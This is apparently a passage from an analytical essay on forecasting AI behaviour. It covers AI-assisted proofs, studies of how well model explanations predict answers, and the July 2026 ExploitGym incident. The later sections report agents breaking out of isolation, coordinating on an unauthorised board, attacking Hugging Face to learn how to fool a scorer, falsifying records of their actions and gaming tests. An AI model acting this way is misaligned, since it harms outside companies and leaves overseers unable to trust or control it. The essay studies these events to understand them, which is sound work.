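Experts followed the finished proof easily. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check it, says he was soon convinced. Victor Wang says the proof was easy to check partly because it is short, since a complete version for readers who know the number theory takes only a few pages.

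But some of the model's choices puzzled them. It built its sequence of fields in a way slightly harder to write down than the usual one, for no clear reason. It also used many primes where Sawin saw that one was enough. The proof was correct, but these two unexpected steps were not signs of hidden strength.

Computers have also checked the proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) translates it into 14,831 lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software verify every step of a proof. An independent version by another system, Aleph Prover, has roughly 33,000 lines. Both versions assume two older theorems without proving them, and *Beyond the Library* checks its statements of those theorems against the original sources.

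It's less clear whether anyone could have followed the model's reasoning while it worked. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* is a summary, so it is probably easier to read than the original reasoning.

### 722 manuscripts at once

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most came from one fixed procedure, with an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time per result.

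Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that some of these results contradicted what specialists believed, while others answered very specific questions. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of asking questions that specific, and suspected that the model had posed them itself.

Readers also disagreed about how well they could follow the manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper about one of his favourite problems. Bad writing could explain both reactions, so they aren't good evidence that the methods are beyond human skill.

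Checking has been uneven. About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean versions, according to Infobae. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. An outside panel that OpenAI consulted did not endorse the results, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

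A Lean check can show that a proof is correct but not that its method is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers that Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, hadn't known about (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

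The best-known result in the batch concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is used to study how prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the function equals zero only at complex numbers whose real part is exactly 1/2, apart from a known set of exceptions. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of a weaker statement, that there are no zeros with real part above 7/8. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called this a colossal shock that he had never expected to see in his lifetime. He also found that the proof used many things that people had already toyed with but hadn't managed to put together. The unit distance proof was a similar case of unexpected success built from familiar parts.

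### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. If the proof is correct, OpenAI's weaker statement is also true, even if OpenAI's own proof is flawed.

Here the answer itself surprised nobody, since mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. The timing did. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had put only a 10 per cent chance on any further Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year. (The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.)

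Tao said in March, before the announcement, that mathematicians were pretty sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. This forecast ruled out a routine calculation but little else. Within days of the announcement, Keating's first impression was that the proof used completely different ideas from OpenAI's, but his opinion may change as people study the argument.

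Alpöge had more foresight than anyone else because he chose the general direction, but he could foresee only the approach and not how Claude would complete it. NDTV's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI Helped Solve 167-Year-Old Math Puzzle* quotes him as saying that he guided the work to "the right situation", after which Claude began to leave him in awe. Claude therefore didn't choose its strategy entirely on its own.

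The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and nobody can yet follow all of it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge himself doesn't understand all the arguments. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said the same of people in general, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

People are nonetheless very confident that the proof is correct. The core of Lean is a small program that checks each step against the rules of logic. Programmers have written several independent versions of it, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof within a day, using several checkers. They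 also confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize.

The people who certified the proof were sure that it worked but could not explain how. This resembles a Vingean position, but their confidence came after the proof was produced and rested on a check rather than on trust in Claude's ability. Such a check would also let people accept a result whose method is beyond human understanding, if one ever appears.

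It's too early to say whether this one is. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has already compressed the proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000, less than half a per cent of its original length. Much of the original was therefore padding, and a human-readable account may follow. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that this could be the "Move 37 moment" of mathematics. Move 37 was a Go move that nobody foresaw but that professionals later understood.

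### The attempts nobody sees

All these examples became famous because they worked. Move 37 is AlphaGo's best-known move, while its strange moves in the fourth game, which it lost, get much less attention. In the reflections by Alon and colleagues, Wood similarly points out that the unit distance proof doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. She expects that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

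OpenAI's October release at least gives the number of problems the model worked on, which IBTimes Australia reports as roughly 4,000. If each of the 372 families counts as one solved problem, the success rate was about 9 per cent. This estimate is rough, because a family can cover several problems and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Still, an observer who knew nothing else about a problem on the list should probably have predicted that the model would fail to solve it.

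The missing failures matter most for the third test, which asks whether an unexpected method makes success more likely. Suppose that 12 of the 372 successes used a method that experts found very surprising. Here are two invented ways in which that could have happened:

| | Familiar method | Surprising method |
|---|---|---|
| First case | 360 solved out of 3,600 (10%) | 12 solved out of 400 (3%) |
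| Second case | 360 solved out of 3,960 (9%) | 12 solved out of 40 (30%) |

An observer who sees the model try something strange should lower the forecast from about 9 per cent to 3 in the first case and raise it to 30 in the second. The published papers would be the same in both cases. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, but to let readers tell the two cases apart, OpenAI would also have to publish how the model tried to solve them.

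## How well people and models forecast what an AI will do

Famous games and proofs are a poor test of forecasting because people chose them after seeing the results. A fairer test is to write down a prediction before the model runs. Researchers have done this with language models since at least 2023, nearly always on short questions whose answers are easy to score.

### Predicting an answer from an explanation

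Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested what they call counterfactual simulatability, which is how well a model's explanation of one answer lets a reader predict its answers to related questions. The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly.
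2. A language model writes related questions, such as "Can penguins fly?"
3. A reader who has seen the first answer and the explanation predicts the model's answer to each related question, or sets the question aside if the explanation implies nothing about it.
4. The researchers put the related questions to the model and count how often the reader was right.

The reader has to predict the model's answer, which may be wrong. The explanation about eagles implies that the model will answer "yes" for penguins. If it answers "no", the answer is correct, but the explanation misled the reader.

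Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on general-knowledge questions and on choosing which of two replies people would prefer. Paid annotators made the predictions for the first task, and GPT-4 made them for the second. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

| Task and explanation | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, explained before answering | 77.3 | 81.1 |
| General knowledge, explained afterwards | 76.8 | 83.9 |
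| Choosing a reply, explained before answering | 86.3 | 93.0 |
| Choosing a reply, explained afterwards | 85.2 | 91.5 |

Guessing would score about 50. The stronger model's explanations were more useful for predicting its answers, and it made little difference whether the model wrote them before or after answering.

In one case from the study, GPT-4 said a BLT would be hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, but then said pork belly would not be hard to find there. The explanation was sensible, but anyone who relied on it would have predicted the wrong second answer. Across the study, how convincing people found an explanation had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how well it predicted the model's answers.

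The scores leave out the related questions that readers set aside, about 41 per cent of those on general knowledge, so readers predicted correctly on only about 47 per cent of all the general-knowledge questions. No readers made predictions without an explanation, so some of the correct ones may have come from common sense about what GPT-4 knows. But the content of the explanations did matter. Accuracy dropped from 83 to 38 per cent when Chen and colleagues made the models defend an answer they had not chosen.

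### How much explanations add

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, supplied the missing comparison. Five language models predicted other models' answers twice, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the predictors' accuracies in the two conditions, the benefit of the explanation is

$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

which is the share of the errors that it removes. For example, raising accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent removes a third of the errors.

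One study used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from real datasets. For example, one case might ask whether a patient has heart disease, and its partner might ask the same about a patient who differs only in age. Across 18 models, explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the predictors' errors. The benefit varied widely by subject, averaging 43 per cent on diabetes cases and 6 per cent on moral dilemmas.

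Some explanations did harm. The table gives the share that led all five predictors to a wrong forecast, for a smaller and a larger model from each family:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (0.6 and 32 billion parameters) | 15.1% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 (1 and 27 billion parameters) | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 (nano and 5.2) | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku and Opus) | 8.8% | 6.4% |
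| Gemini 3 (Flash and Pro) | 5.8% | 7.8% |

The smallest models were clearly worse, but size made no consistent difference among the commercial models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

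Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues calculated that a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question could have removed only 78 per cent of the errors. The model's explanations removed 36 per cent, which means that much of its behaviour was predictable in principle but not from them.

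Explanations helped people less than they helped these predictors. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to variations on yes/no questions. With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a net gain of about 14 questions in 700 that may be due to chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some volunteers even dropped a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's answer.

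The volunteers did worst on questions that reversed an assumption, such as asking about a French president instead of a French king. They got 36 per cent of these right without an explanation and 40 per cent with one, both below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The explanations often didn't cover the condition that had changed.

Hong and Roth also used two language models as predictors. The weaker one gained about 30 percentage points from explanations. The stronger one gained about 15, largely because it already predicted better without them. Part of both gains may come from guessing more often, since the models could decide that an answer was impossible to infer instead of guessing.

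### Whether a model is its own best forecaster

A model might know things about itself that no outsider can see. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations removed 30 to 36 per cent of the predictors' errors, depending on the family, and the replacements removed 28 to 33 per cent. They take this small but consistent difference as evidence of self-knowledge, though the replacements provided at least 88 per cent of the benefit in every family.

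Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, set a harder test, based on odd behaviour they found in real conversations. In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a random-number function. The model misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30.

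The predictor in this test sees the conversation and a proposed edit, and forecasts whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. An edit counts as making a difference if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as making none if it moves the rate by 15 or less. The test excludes cases in between.

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, first received three tools that read the other model's internal states. None of the tools improved its forecasts, and two other predictors did no better with them. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

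They then trained two Qwen models to forecast how edits would change the models' own behaviour. Both improved substantially. On new cases, they scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, which had received no such training, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each trained on records of their own behaviour and of the other's. Each model forecast the other's behaviour as well as the other forecast its own.

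The outsiders in the two studies knew different amounts, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Mayne's. Mayne's outsiders had only the question and the answer, while Karvonen's had learned from many records of what the target model did. Self-knowledge may give a model a small advantage over an outsider that disappears once the outsider has studied the model's past behaviour. Karvonen's study used only two small models for this comparison, so it can't settle the question.

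For a supervisor, records of a model's behaviour may therefore be more useful than the model's account of itself. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

An observer who can run the model can also test an edit directly instead of forecasting its effect. A full investigation of one behaviour, with several edits and many repeated attempts, cost one or two dollars.

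### Answers rather than strategies

None of these studies measures forecasts of strategy. The predictors forecast a yes or no, a choice between two options, or whether a named behaviour would become more or less common. The last comes closest, because some of the behaviours are ways of doing a task. For example, one model that was converting code to another programming language replaced the user's data with a sine wave. But the predictor reads about the sine wave first and only has to forecast whether an edit would change how often the model does this. An engineer trying to predict the model's method would have to think of the sine wave unprompted.

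*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this kind of test from forward simulation, in which the reader predicts the model's output for an input without having seen its answer to a similar one. A supervisor who gives an agent a new task has to do forward simulation, usually with no explanation to read because the agent hasn't started.

Forecasts of an AI's strategy are harder to score than forecasts of its answers. Chen and colleagues point out that many different summaries of a document can fit the same explanation, so a reader's guess will rarely match what the model writes. They suggest showing the reader the real output mixed with fakes and asking which is real. Researchers could do the same with strategies by giving an engineer four plans and asking which one the agent will follow.

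Such a test would still be too easy, because it shows the engineer the right plan, whereas Vinge couldn't think of what his character would do. A better test would have the engineer write the list, as in the flat-file example, and assign some probability to "none of these". If the engineer assigned 5 per cent to that option and agents used an unlisted strategy in 30 per cent of tasks, their methods would be hard to foresee in Vinge's sense. No published study seems to have done this for language models, so the best available evidence about strategy comes from cases where agents surprised their developers.

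### The attack on Hugging Face

The best documented case happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym. In each task of this benchmark, an agent has to break into a piece of software using one specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the setting as a secure environment.

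METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

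METR's investigators read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the benchmark, but within hours of starting the board they had already worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. They believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answer in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

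In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators, lists five things she had got very wrong before investigating. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, that reports of them leaving notes for each other might be garbled, and that they wanted the answers. She was also surprised that agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others, and that they tried to falsify the records of what they had done. She held these expectations even though she had already read OpenAI's first public account of the attack. She knew what the agents had done to Hugging Face but could not work out from that why they did it or how they had organised it.

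Some of this conduct was broadly foreseeable. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and METR thinks that impossible tasks push agents to look for ways to cheat. Agents had also used OpenAI's systems to communicate with each other in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions a report of 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by fabricating results or hiding what they had done.

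Someone who had studied these records could reasonably have forecast that some agents would cheat and that some would contact each other, but probably no one could have forecast that 700 of them would attack an outside company to learn about a check that didn't exist.

### Understanding it afterwards

Most of what the agents did makes sense once one knows they believed the check was real. People who fear an examiner also try to find out how the examiner marks. But as with the unit distance proof, being able to explain the behavior afterward doesn't mean anyone could have predicted it.

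Karvonen and colleagues give a smaller example of the same difference. In four published cases, researchers had used an interpretability tool to find the cause of a model's odd behaviour, and Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four from a description of the behaviour. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated some of the prompts in its training data into English but not the responses. Predicting that reply would have been much harder than guessing its cause afterwards.

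To reconstruct the July attack, investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits to analyse some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could read only a fraction themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR warns that this model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators themselves mistook an agent's name on the message board for the label of a project phase, and realised this only on their third visit.

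At least 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained actions that the agents had falsified. The falsified actions that the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. The broad outline of the incident is probably right, since it rests on thousands of messages as well as the transcripts, but the details are less certain.

### Forecasting with the wrong goal

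Vinge's and Yudkowsky's cases all assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to do. If the driver has secretly decided to go to the beach instead of the airport, the passenger will be wrong about both the route and the destination, and the driver's skill only makes the car more likely to reach the beach.

Observers of the ExploitGym agents could have made this mistake. Someone who thought the agents were trying to do their assigned tasks would have expected each one to work alone and either solve its task or fail. Someone who thought they only wanted a passing score would have expected them to cheat, submit the answers they had worked out, and then stop. Forecasting what they did next required knowing about their mistaken belief as well as their goal.

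Even that would not explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing in order to gather information for others. METR mentions that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in certain cases, which could have contributed, but the investigators didn't look into it. An observer could not have predicted this behavior from the instructions or the scoring rule.

An observer who knew the agents' goal and assumed they were capable enough to reach it would also have forecast the outcome wrongly. Hundreds of agents worked for days on fooling the scorer, but they had found no general way to do it by 13 July, when the period that METR studied ended.

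When the goal is in doubt, a surprising step is evidence about the goal as well as about ability. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a program. The engineer gives a 95 per cent chance that the agent will try to repair it and a 5 per cent chance that it will only try to make the tests pass. An agent with the first goal would begin by studying how the tests are scored in 1 per cent of cases, and an agent with the second goal in 40 per cent. If the agent does begin that way, the probability that it has the second goal becomes

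$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.40}{0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.68$$

The engineer then has to revise two forecasts. These invented success rates assume that the odd step matters only for what it reveals about the goal:

| | Program works | Tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent tries to repair the program | 90% | 90% |
| If the agent only tries to pass the tests | 10% | 99% |
| Forecast before the odd step | 86% | 90% |
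| Forecast after the odd step | 36% | 96% |

An engineer who never considered the second goal would have no reason to be less confident that the program will work, and might even take the agent's interest in the scoring as a sign of thoroughness.
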